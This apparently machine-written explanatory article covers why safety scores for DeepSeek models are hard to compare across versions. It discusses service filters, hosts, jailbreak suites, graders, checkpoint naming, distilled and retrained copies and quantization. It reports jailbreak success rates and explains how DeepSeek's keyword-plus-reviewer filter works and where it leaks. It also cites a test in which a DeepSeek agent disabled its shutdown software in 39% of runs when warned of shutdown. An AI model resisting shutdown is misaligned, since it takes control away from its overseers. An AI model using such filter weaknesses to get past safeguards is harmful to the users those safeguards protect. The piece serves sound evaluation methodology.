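# Comparing safety measurements across DeepSeek versions: what distorts them and which trends hold

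## What a safety score for a DeepSeek model measures

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models. Since December 2024 it has released new or revised models every few weeks or months, and it lets anyone download its main ones. Government institutes, companies and research groups test these models for safety. They send a model harmful requests, or put it in charge of a simulated task, and count how often it does something it should not. The results are percentages, which people naturally compare by date to see whether DeepSeek's models have become safer.

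In one published test of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025, attacks succeeded 100% of the time. In another, about 12% of its answers were unsafe. These figures can both be right because they measure different things. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that end in an answer the tester counts as harmful. An unsafe rate is the share of all answers that the tester labels unsafe, whether or not anyone tried to trick the model. A model that refuses 88 out of 100 plainly worded requests may still answer every request in a different set when those requests are disguised.

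### The releases from V3 to V4.1

A checkpoint is one fixed set of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. R1 and R1-0528 are different checkpoints, though people often call both R1. The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), which lists changes to the company's official API, the paid interface programs use to send requests to its models.

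| Checkpoint | Release date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | General chat model, successor to V2.5 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Reasoning model built on the V3 base |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Update of V3 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Update of R1 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | One checkpoint with a thinking and a non-thinking mode |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | Update of V3.1 |
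| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | Experimental version of V3.2 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Full V3.2 release |
| V4 Pro 0424 | 24 April 2026 | Preview of V4 Pro |
| V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August 2026 | General release of V4 Pro |
| V4.1 Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Update of V4.1 Flash |

Some sources differ from these dates by a day. For example, the release list beside DeepSeek's news posts (DeepSeek, 2026) dates V3-0324 to 25 March. The table omits several releases: V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek served for two weeks in December 2025; the smaller V4 Flash, which came out with the V4 Pro preview and was updated on 31 July 2026; an experimental V4 Flash that could read images, released on 21 August; and the launch version of V4.1 Flash, released on 10 September. As of 23 November 2026, DeepSeek listed no model newer than V4.1 Flash-1017.

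The changes between versions differ greatly in size. For the July update of V4 Flash, DeepSeek kept the architecture and parameter count and repeated only the post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model that can already predict text how to behave. DeepSeek (2026) announced at the launch of V4.1 Flash that the model has a new architecture, new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

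Small version changes can matter as much for safety as large ones, because developers teach refusal largely in post-training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company collected 106,000 prompts with model answers that annotators had marked safe or unsafe, and used them to train a reward model, which only scores answers. Its score was one of the training signals in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning. That stage ran for 1,700 steps, and the general data, which included the safety examples, was used only in the final 400. A developer can redo this kind of training between two releases without noticeably changing the model's scores on mathematics or coding benchmarks.

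### The model and the service

The safety of a model is how a checkpoint behaves with nothing between it and the user. The safety of a service is what reaches the user of a particular product built on that checkpoint, including the effects of any software the host has added. The host is whoever runs the weights and answers requests, which may be DeepSeek, another company, or the testers themselves. Behavior trained into the weights stays with them when a different host runs them, but many other protections do not.

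The most important addition is a service filter, which is software outside the model that blocks or withdraws answers. DeepSeek has one in its app and, since November 2026, has offered developers optional safety checks on its API. DeepSeek also releases its models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and change. A downloaded copy comes without DeepSeek's filter, though whoever runs it may add their own.

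Whether the safety of the service or the safety of the model matters more depends on the decision being made. A school deciding whether pupils may use the DeepSeek app needs to know about the service. An official worried about what a criminal could do with a private copy needs to know about the model, and also how easily the copy's owner could retrain it to stop refusing. A company building a customer chatbot on a rented copy needs to test the chatbot itself, because neither score is a good substitute.

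Tests run through a filtered service give stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. If a tester receives many harmful answers, the model must have written them, so the result counts against both the model and the filter. If the tester receives few, the model may have refused, or it may have complied and the filter caught the answers. A low rate therefore does not show how the model would behave without the filter.

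### The score as a function

The filter is one of several things that shape a result besides the checkpoint. It helps to write the score as a function with seven arguments:

S(model, host, filter, prompt, sampling, attacks, grader)

| Argument | What it covers |
|---|---|
| model | The checkpoint |
| host | Whoever runs the weights, and how. Some hosts use quantization: they store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs more cheaply |
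| filter | The service filter, if there is one |
| prompt | What surrounds the request: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the chat template (the markup that turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens, or text units, that the model reads) and the thinking mode |
| sampling | The temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each next token is, and the number of attempts at each request |
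| attacks | The harmful requests and their form. A direct request puts the matter plainly. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and an attack suite is the fixed or adaptive collection of jailbreaks in a test |
| grader | The person, rule or model that labels each answer safe, unsafe or refused |

For a test with one attempt at each of N requests, the arithmetic is short. Call the requests q₁ to q_N and the answers that come back y₁ to y_N. Let g(q, y) equal 1 if the grader labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. Then

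S = [g(q₁, y₁) + g(q₂, y₂) + … + g(q_N, y_N)] / N

The attacks argument supplies the list of requests, the grader supplies g, and the other five arguments help determine each y. A higher S means a less safe result, but some testers instead publish the share of safe answers or refusals, where higher is better. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a published score is only an estimate of the average over many repetitions.

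Changing only the prompt can change a safety score substantially. Fangcun AI, a safety-testing group in Beijing, ran V4.1 Flash-1017 as an agent, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the model, when warned of imminent shutdown, disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The same checkpoint did so in 2% of tests when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. If one group had published the 39% for an older version and another group the 2% for a newer one, the newer version would have seemed much safer.

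A score for harmful answers depends just as much on which attacks the testers use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek checkpoints in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak. This figure doesn't measure how often R1-0528 answers direct requests. CAISI also measured how often agents built on the model followed malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 did so 12 times as often, on average, as agents based on the leading US models in the test. This result measures a different kind of safety failure, and neither result can be converted into the other.

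The grader's verdict depends largely on which text it is given. A reasoning model such as R1 writes a reasoning trace before its final answer. When DeepSeek trained R1, its safety reward model scored the trace and the answer together, while the helpfulness reward was based on the answer alone. Outside testers also have to choose which text to grade. If a trace works through the harmful details and the final answer then declines, a grader given both may label the response unsafe, while a grader given only the answer will probably record a refusal.

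### What the difference between two scores isolates

To claim that a new version is safer than an old one is to claim something about the first argument of S. The published numbers, however, come with all seven. Let c stand for the six arguments other than the model, and suppose that someone tested the old checkpoint under conditions c₁ and the new one under conditions c₂. The difference between the scores splits into two parts:

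S(new, c₂) − S(old, c₁) = [S(new, c₂) − S(old, c₂)] + [S(old, c₂) − S(old, c₁)]

The first bracket compares the two checkpoints under the same conditions, so it gives the effect of the model. The second bracket contains only the old checkpoint, so any difference there comes from the conditions. The difference on the left isolates the effect of the model if the second bracket is zero, and holding every other argument fixed guarantees that. Otherwise, somebody has to measure the second bracket and subtract it.

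In a hypothetical example, two laboratories measure attack success rates for a developer's old and new checkpoints. All conditions are the same except the filter.

| | Tester's own machine, no filter | Developer's service, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 60% | 20% |
| New checkpoint | 65% | 25% |

The first laboratory downloads the old checkpoint and publishes 60%. A year later, the second laboratory tests the new checkpoint through the developer's service and publishes 25%. The new checkpoint is 5 points worse in each column, but anyone who compares the two published results sees a fall of 35 points and concludes that the developer has made its model much safer. In the equation, −35 = (25 − 20) + (20 − 60), so the change of model added 5 points and the filter removed 40.

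The filter in this example is a confound, a condition that changes along with the model version and could itself explain the difference in scores. The new checkpoint might really have been better, but readers can't tell from the two published scores alone.

If the second laboratory knew that the filter removes 40 points, it could correct the old result from 60% to 20% and make a fair comparison. But the effect of a condition can depend on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose the filter often misses the new checkpoint's harmful answers because of their wording, and the bottom-right cell is 50% instead of 25%. The filter then takes 40 points off the old checkpoint's result but only 15 off the new one's. The new checkpoint is 5 points worse without the filter and 30 points worse with it. A correction worked out on R1 may therefore be wrong for V4 Pro.

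The safest course is to test both checkpoints in one exercise, as CAISI did with R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. Even then, some settings can't be held constant. R1 always reasons before it answers, V3.1 can answer with or without reasoning, and V4 Pro 0813 has three levels of thinking effort. Anyone comparing R1-0528 with V3.1 must decide which mode of V3.1 to use, and neither choice is neutral. Matching the settings as closely as possible suits a question about the weights, while running each checkpoint as its developer recommends is closer to what users will encounter. Reporting more than one mode takes extra test runs, but readers then don't have to guess how the choice of mode affects the score.

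### Why DeepSeek is a hard case

These problems arise with any developer's models, but they are worse with DeepSeek, partly because of how it distributes them. When a company keeps its weights private, outside testers have to go through the company or an approved partner, so there are few possible hosts. DeepSeek offers its models through its own app and API, but it also released the R1 weights to the public. It continued with V4, calling the preview versions open-source, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026). Two groups can therefore test "DeepSeek V4 Pro" in the same week, one through DeepSeek's interface and the other on rented hardware, and have different hosts, filters and system prompts even if they ask the same questions.

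The other reason is how often DeepSeek updates its models. Including releases not in the table, its change log has 14 dates for new or revised models between 26 December 2024 and 17 October 2026, an average of one every seven weeks. Careful evaluations take longer than some of these intervals. When NIST published the CAISI results on 30 September 2025, the newest DeepSeek model they covered was V3.1. DeepSeek had by then replaced it on its API with V3.1-Terminus on 22 September and V3.2-Exp on 29 September. Groups that start a few weeks apart easily end up testing different checkpoints, and each is likely to use its own attack suite and grader, so the version and the method change together.

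Open weights also let people repeat tests on old versions, which closed models don't allow once a service drops them. DeepSeek's service now routes requests for V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash, so no one can repeat a test of V4 Flash there, but a downloaded checkpoint doesn't change. vLLM is a widely used program for serving language models, and its guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists both the launch weights and the 1017 update of that model. Anyone with the hardware can test both, keep the other six arguments the same, and measure directly what the October update did to the model.

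## Filters on DeepSeek's service and the unfiltered weights

In the safety appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek reports safety results for V3 and R1 with and without its service filter, which it calls a risk control system. On direct requests, adding the filter changes the unsafe rate more than replacing V3 with R1 does.

### How the risk control system works

The system acts after the model has answered. It first compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in unsafe or ethically difficult conversations. It flags only conversations with a match, pastes the question and answer into a prepared prompt and sends that to DeepSeek-V3. V3 checks the answer against a written list of safety standards and returns an analysis and the number of each standard that the answer breaks, or −1 if it breaks none. Depending on the result, the system may withdraw the exchange.

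V3 reviews R1's answers as well as its own. DeepSeek chose it as a balance between effectiveness and efficiency, and the keyword step presumably keeps costs down too, because only flagged conversations need a second model. The drawback is that both steps have to work for the filter to catch anything. Let k be the share of a model's unsafe answers that follow a message with a keyword match, and let r be the share of those that V3 rejects. If the raw rate is the rate without the filter, then

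filtered unsafe rate = raw unsafe rate × (1 − k × r)

If k were 80%, for example, at least a fifth of the unsafe answers would get through, even if V3 never made a mistake.

The review prompt contains eleven standards. Some cover what most testers mean by safety, such as advice on making weapons, committing cybercrime or self-harm. Others require answers to comply with local policies and laws, or forbid predicting a stock market crash within the next six months, promising to telephone the user or promising to sign a contract. The filter can therefore withdraw answers that an outside safety tester would consider harmless, so a high refusal rate on DeepSeek's service does not only reflect protection against dangerous requests.

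DeepSeek published the full review prompt but not the keyword list, and it recommends that other companies running R1 build a similar system. An outside group with a copy of V3 can rebuild the review step but has to guess the keywords. If it sends every conversation to the reviewer instead, its filter will be stricter than DeepSeek's.

The filter could also change over time, because the reviewer is itself a DeepSeek checkpoint. If the company replaced V3 with V3-0324 as the reviewer, R1's filtered score could change even though R1's weights had not.

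### Results with and without the filter

To test the models, DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 categories of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe or rejected. To count as safe, an answer had to be relevant, acknowledge the risk in the question and caution the user. The rejected label covered both the model's own refusals and answers the filter withdrew.

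For a second test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and randomly combined them with questions from the same set. It also revised the grading instructions so that GPT-4o would look more closely for signs of manipulation. Part of the difference between the direct and jailbreak results could therefore come from the new grading instructions, but this doesn't affect comparisons within either test.

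| | Direct requests: unsafe | Direct requests: refused | Jailbreaks: unsafe | Jailbreaks: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, no filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3, with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| R1, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

R1 has a higher unsafe rate than V3 in all four like-for-like comparisons, but the size of the gap depends on the filter. Under jailbreaks, R1 is 49.5 points worse on the raw weights and 2.0 points worse behind the filter. On direct requests, the gaps are 7.6 and 3.2 points. Someone who tested only the service would conclude that R1 was almost as hard to jailbreak as V3, even though the downloaded R1 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as the downloaded V3.

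Mixing the two conditions can reverse the result. Suppose a reader finds the raw score for V3 on direct requests in one publication, 17.6%, and the filtered score for R1 in another, 8.5%. The unsafe rate seems to have halved. Splitting the difference as in the previous section gives

8.5 − 17.6 = (8.5 − 5.3) + (5.3 − 17.6)

or −9.1 = 3.2 − 12.3. The change of model made the result 3.2 points worse, and the filter more than made up for it. With the jailbreak scores the false improvement is larger, from 36.4% to 4.3%. The opposite mix, filtered V3 against raw R1, gives a rise from 2.3% to 85.9%, which greatly exaggerates a real deterioration.

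The filter's effect on V3 predicts its effect on R1 much better as a proportion than as a fixed number of points. Under jailbreaks, the filter lets through 6.3% of V3's unsafe answers. Applying that share to R1's raw unsafe rate predicts 5.4% with the filter on, and DeepSeek measured 4.3%. On direct requests, the same method predicts 7.6% for R1, against a measured 8.5%. Subtracting a fixed number of points fails badly. The filter takes 34.1 points off V3's unsafe rate under jailbreaks, and taking the same amount off R1's raw rate predicts 51.8%. In terms of the formula, k × r was roughly the same for both models as long as the requests were the same. But these are only two models from the same base, so the proportional correction may still fail for a later one.

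### Why R1 scores better under attack

With the filter on, R1's unsafe rate is lower under jailbreaks (4.3%) than on direct requests (8.5%), and V3 shows the same pattern. DeepSeek's summary that jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate of every model it tested is true only for the rows without the filter.

The jailbreaks did work on R1 itself, whose raw unsafe rate more than tripled. What changed was the share of unsafe answers that got past the filter:

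- On direct requests the filter removed about 66% of R1's unsafe answers and let 34% through, and 25.2 × 0.34 is about 8.5.
- Under jailbreaks it removed about 95% and let 5% through, and 85.9 × 0.05 is about 4.3.

DeepSeek doesn't explain why the filter did so much better against jailbreaks, but its design suggests two reasons. The software searches the user's message for keywords, and a jailbreak template adds text that may contain one, which would raise k. Under the first of the eleven standards, the reviewer also has to watch for attempts to manipulate the model, which would raise r. Neither effect is certain to carry over to jailbreaks that differ from DeepSeek's templates. DeepSeek built the filter, wrote the questions and collected the templates, and nothing in the appendix indicates that it kept the test separate from the work on the keyword list. The 95% is therefore good evidence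 about attacks the company already knew, but weaker evidence about new ones.

The filter also removes some acceptable answers. On direct requests, the share of R1's answers labeled safe falls from 69.2% to 64.2% when the filter is on, while the refusal rate rises by 21.7 points. If the filtered and unfiltered rows come from the same set of answers, nearly a quarter of the additional refusals replaced answers that GPT-4o had labeled safe. Under jailbreaks the proportion is only about 4%, because R1 gave few safe answers to begin with. A tester who reports only an attack success rate will miss this loss of safe answers.

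The filter's effect also varies by subject. It removed 77% of R1's unsafe answers about illegal and criminal behavior but only 54% of those about discrimination, perhaps because requests about crime contain more recognizable terms. DeepSeek writes that R1 does exceptionally well on illegal and criminal behavior, which fits its unsafe rate of 6.6% with the filter. Without the filter, R1's rate in that group was 28.9%, the highest of the six models compared, so the praise does not apply to the downloadable model.

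The filter seems to work about as well in other languages. DeepSeek ran a version of the test in 50 languages, with 9,330 questions, and gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and 0 for an unsafe answer. The filter raised R1's score from 74.2% to 85.9% of the possible points. Scoring the Chinese and English results the same way also gives a gain of about 12 percentage points. This scoring favors a filter, since withdrawing an unsafe answer gains 4 points and withdrawing a safe one loses only 1.

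### Which routes carry the filter

DeepSeek says it deployed the risk control system in its "official DeepSeek services", but doesn't specify in the safety appendix whether that means the app, the website, the official API or all of them. Other sources provide good evidence that the system covers the app and the website, but much weaker evidence that it covers the API.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor prompts and answers in the official app. They interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics. These filters don't quite match the system described in *DeepSeek-R1*, which runs after each round of conversation, so the app may have more than one filter. When a filter overwrites an answer, the user may see part of it before it disappears. A tester who saves only the final text would then record a refusal,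 while one who records the screen might count a harmful answer.

*R1dacted* (2025), a study of political censorship in R1, found that chatbots on developers' own websites censored many prompts that the downloaded models answered. The difference was especially large for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The researchers could not see how the websites' extra layer of censorship worked. Their finding is evidence that DeepSeek's website has a filter, but it concerns politics and doesn't indicate how well such a filter would stop a request for help with a weapon.

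Some political censorship is also in the weights. CAISI found it when testing DeepSeek's models in 2025. As TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out, CAISI ran the weights locally, so an external service filter could not have caused it. A political refusal in the app can come from the weights or from a service filter.

An API can also have a filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes instead of text for some sensitive prompts, and interprets this as a sign that software blocked the prompts before they reached the model. The unsafe rate depends on whether testers count such errors as safe responses or exclude them. If 20 of 100 requests return errors and 20 of the other 80 receive harmful answers, the unsafe rate is 20% with the errors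 counted and 25% with them excluded. When DeepSeek tested models on public benchmarks, it counted requests blocked by a filter as safe responses.

The most informative result on DeepSeek's official API is from May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that its jailbreaks of V4 Pro through that API succeeded 98–100% of the time. Any filter on the API therefore stopped at most 2% of the harmful answers these attacks would otherwise have obtained. A filter that removed 95% of harmful answers, for example, would have kept the success rate at or below 5%, even if the model itself refused nothing.

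That doesn't prove that the API had no filter, since it may have had one that these attacks didn't trigger. Struppek and colleagues also found that the API blocked every direct request. They attribute this to the model's built-in safeguards, which is plausible, but only testing the downloaded weights with the same requests could rule out a filter.

The history of the API filter is therefore unclear. DeepSeek may never have applied the 2025 system to the API, or it may have applied it and later removed or changed it. None of these works settles the question or measures the same filter at two dates. The only dated change is from November 2026, when DeepSeek added optional API checks. Later API results need a note saying whether the tester turned them on. Fangcun AI tested V4.1 Flash-1017 before these checks were available. According to Reuters, the group used the public API between 4 and 25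 October.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with and without guardrails and finds it much safer through "a guarded API". The published summary doesn't identify who supplied the guardrails, so readers can't tell whether they are DeepSeek's optional checks.

### Rivals tested with their filters on

Comparisons between DeepSeek and models with private weights are often uneven. Testers who download DeepSeek's weights run the model without its service's filter, while a closed model's score includes the effect of any filters on its developer's service.

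DeepSeek acknowledges this in *DeepSeek-R1*. The paper reports scores for DeepSeek's own models with and without the filter, and treats each score for another company's model as the combined result of the model and any external controls. Under jailbreaks, the unsafe rate was 12.1% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, 26.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 30.4% for GPT-4o. The filter lowered R1's rate from 85.9%, far above all three, to 4.3%, below all three.

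The filtered results are fairer for comparing products, although the comparison should include refusals. R1's service refused 87.3% of the jailbreak requests, o1 refused 79.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 21.9%. The unfiltered comparison is between a model on its own and services, so it shows what someone with a private copy of R1 could obtain compared with an OpenAI customer, but not how much safer o1's weights are than R1's.

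DeepSeek nevertheless describes R1's "inherent safety level" as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. On direct requests, the two gave unsafe answers at similar rates, 25.2% for raw R1 and 22.0% for GPT-4o. The underlying models may be even closer if OpenAI's filters caught some of GPT-4o's unsafe answers. Under jailbreaks, raw R1's rate is 55.5 points higher, so the two are not comparable. An OpenAI filter could in principle account for the whole gap, but only if GPT-4o's weights were as easy to jailbreak as R1's, and DeepSeek offers no evidence of that.

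US government tests have the same asymmetry. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with several others, including DeepSeek V4. For the safeguard tests, CAISI ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their public safeguards, including any specialized classifiers (programs that detect dangerous subjects). It downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai weights and ran them on its own servers without adding safeguards. CAISI warns that tests through DeepSeek's and Z.ai's APIs could give different results, especially for safeguards and security.

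The choice is reasonable for studying misuse, because a person who wants harmful help from DeepSeek V4 can run it without a filter, while a customer of a US company usually can't do the same with its models. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of each developer's safety training. CAISI may be able to measure that effect, because its capability tests in the same assessment used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off. Running the harmful requests on those versions too would let CAISI compare all the models without such safeguards.

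Filters may also explain part of the 86-point gap that CAISI measured under a common jailbreak, where R1-0528 answered 94% of requests and the US reference models answered 8% (NIST, 2025). The 94% is for weights without a service filter. If the US models' filters were on, the filters' share of the gap depends on how much they caught.

This also affects claims that DeepSeek is catching up with its rivals or falling behind. If a US company strengthens its filter, tests comparing its service with DeepSeek's raw weights will show DeepSeek falling behind, even if neither model has changed.

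### Choosing a route for a test

Each way of reaching a DeepSeek model suits a different question.

| Route | Service filter | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | Yes, though its details may have changed since 2025 | What the public receives from that product at the time of the test |
| Official API without the optional checks | Unclear. Any filter did almost nothing against the jailbreaks of Struppek and colleagues in May 2026 | What a developer's program receives if the developer adds no protection |
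| Official API with the optional checks | Yes, since November 2026 | What the program receives when the developer uses DeepSeek's protection |
| Downloaded weights on the tester's own machine | None, unless the tester adds one | How the checkpoint behaves by itself |

Testing the downloaded weights is the best way to tell whether training made a new version safer. Such tests don't show the worst case for misuse, because people who download the weights can also retrain them. CAISI makes this point about its own tests, which measured only how easily people could misuse the models through prompts.

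The app or website is the right place to test the product's safety, but old results from it are hard to reproduce. To repeat DeepSeek's filtered R1 test, a tester would need R1 and the keyword list and reviewer used at the time. Filtered scores from 2025 and 2026 can show that the service as a whole became safer if the testers used the same requests and grading, but they can't by themselves show whether DeepSeek improved the model or the filter.

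## Which model answered: names, copies and outside hosts

The choice of route determines which filters may act on an answer, but not which checkpoint produced it. Each API request includes a model name, which the host matches to a set of weights and runs with its own software and settings. Those weights may not be the ones the tester expects, and the host may have altered them.

### Names that move to new checkpoints

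Until 2026, DeepSeek's official API offered its main models under two names, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner. When the company released a new checkpoint, it usually pointed one or both names at the new weights, so programs switched models without any change to their code. DeepSeek's change log gives the dates:

| From | deepseek-chat | deepseek-reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | (not yet in use) |
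| 20 January 2025 | V3 | R1 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | R1 |
| 28 May 2025 | V3-0324 | R1-0528 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1, non-thinking | V3.1, thinking |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, non-thinking | V3.1-Terminus, thinking |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, non-thinking | V3.2-Exp, thinking |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2, non-thinking | V3.2, thinking |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 Flash, non-thinking | V4 Flash, thinking |

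DeepSeek scheduled the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner to end on 24 July 2026. From V3 onwards, each name covered seven checkpoints, and deepseek-chat had pointed to several older models before V3. A test that ran from 20 to 30 September 2025 would have collected answers from three checkpoints under a single name. The log contains at least one apparent error. In the entry for 20 January 2025, DeepSeek introduces deepseek-reasoner as R1, then tells developers that the name calls V3.

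The meaning of a comparison between the two names also depends on its date. The names pointed to different weights until 21 August 2025, when they began pointing to two modes of one checkpoint. In April 2026, both moved from V3.2 to V4 Flash, the smaller of the two new V4 models. Anyone who reran a 2025 test script in May 2026 to see whether DeepSeek had become safer would have tested V4 Flash, not V4 Pro.

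DeepSeek also reassigns the newer names, even though they contain version numbers. The name deepseek-v4-pro pointed to the April preview until 13 August 2026 and to V4 Pro 0813 afterwards. DeepSeek (2026) told developers in its announcement of that release that model names "remain unchanged". The name deepseek-v4-flash has covered the preview, the July update and, since September, V4.1 Flash. The app can also differ from the API. On 31 July, DeepSeek updated V4 Flash on the API but did not change the models in the app or on the website.

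For tests through the official API, the model name and the date of the requests together usually identify the checkpoint. Struppek and colleagues published their jailbreak results for V4 Pro in May 2026, so they must have tested the preview, not V4 Pro 0813. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used DeepSeek's own API and appeared on 14 July, so it must also have tested the preview.

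Some outside hosts give each checkpoint its own name. Microsoft's *DeepSeek* catalogue lists V3-0324, V3.1 and V3.2 separately, and Google Cloud's *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives that model the ID deepseek-v3.2-maas. These names show which checkpoint the host intends to serve, but not how the host runs it.

### Small models reported as R1

Along with R1, which has 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek released six much smaller models that have R1 in their names but don't share its weights. DeepSeek made them by distillation, training four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta on about 800,000 samples, largely text that R1 had written.

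Researchers sometimes drop the distinction. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, studied a model they call DeepSeek-R1-70B and describe as a variant of Llama-3.3-70B. In parts of the paper they shorten the name to DeepSeek-R1, so a reader who starts with those parts would think the findings are about the large model.

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecommunications company China Unicom measured how much the starting model matters. They ran a Chinese safety benchmark on all six distilled models and on the Qwen or Llama model they name as the base of each. One part of the benchmark has multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content and is scored by accuracy. The other has risky questions that a model should decline and is scored by harm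 rate, the share of those questions that the model answers harmfully.

| Starting model | Accuracy before and after distillation | Harm rate before and after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
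| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

After distillation, accuracy still ranges from 54.4% to 82.6%, and the three models that scored best before still score best. A result reported for "R1" that actually came from one of these models therefore depends partly on safety training at Alibaba or Meta. Distillation lowered accuracy in four models and raised it in two, and the harm rate also fell in four and rose in two.

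The difference is much larger for political censorship. *R1dacted* collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, by refusing or by giving a stock pro-government answer. The distilled models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, and V3 about 13%. R1's own rate is 100% because the collection includes only prompts it censored. This selection exaggerates the gap between R1 and V3, but it can hardly explain by itself why the distilled models censored almost nothing.

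Rager and colleagues nevertheless found that their 70-billion-parameter distilled model refused a range of topics sensitive to the Chinese government, including Taiwan and human rights. Their program searched for forbidden topics, had the model write six requests about each, and counted a topic as refused if at least half the attempts failed. Such a search can find refusals that are rare in a fixed set of prompts. But the *R1dacted* prompts cover many of the same topics, so the difference in method may not fully explain the conflict.

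### Retrained versions

Open weights also let a host retrain a model and offer the result under a similar name. The search company Perplexity made R1 1776 by retraining R1 with 40,000 prompts in several languages about roughly 300 censored topics. *R1dacted* sent its 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API, and the model censored none. Microsoft has also published a retrained R1, called MAI-DS-R1. Safety scores for these two models reflect Perplexity's or Microsoft's training as well as DeepSeek's.

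Retraining can also make a model refuse more. Zhang, Lei and colleagues retrained R1 and its six distilled models on about 50,000 safety instructions and reasoning problems. Across the series, the refusal rate on risky questions rose by 18.39 points and the harm rate fell by 1.45 points. The team published the retrained models under names such as DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Testing that model as if it were R1 would make R1 look safer than the version DeepSeek released.

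### Quantization

R1 1776 also provides the clearest evidence that a host can change a model's refusals without retraining it. Rager and colleagues compared two copies of the 70-billion-parameter version, one with 16-bit weights and one quantized to 8 bits. The 8-bit copy refused 10 groups of politically sensitive topics that the 16-bit copy did not. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API was serving the 8-bit copy, although Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The fix may be why *R1dacted* found no censorship through Perplexity's API, but the two studies may also have tested models of different sizes.

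More recent experiments show that quantization can make a model refuse more or less often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made 4-bit copies of three small chat models, none of them from DeepSeek, and gave each copy and its original the same requests. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. In a separate stress test, quantizing Qwen2.5-3B raised its rate of harmful answers from 18.0% to 24.2%, as judged by an AI grader. By Kaya's own labels the rise was larger, at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

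Quantization rounds every weight, and Kaya then tested whether the rounding errors affect refusal through their size or their pattern. Random errors of the same size moved refusal by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and scaling them up or down changed it roughly in proportion. The pattern therefore matters, and the number of bits doesn't predict how refusal will change. For example, two copies of Qwen2.5-3B made with different programs both used 5.00 bits per weight, but one gave harmful answers 4.1 points more often than the original, while the other showed no shift.

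The 8-bit copies in Kaya's study had nearly the same rates as the originals, unlike the 8-bit R1 1776. This may be because Perplexity had trained R1 1776 to stop refusing. Rager and colleagues suggest that quantization can bring back restrictions that a developer has removed, and Kaya's models had not been retrained in a comparable way.

None of these experiments used a full-size DeepSeek checkpoint. They are a good reason to test any quantized copy of one, but they don't show how to correct its score, because quantization raises scores for some models and lowers them for others.

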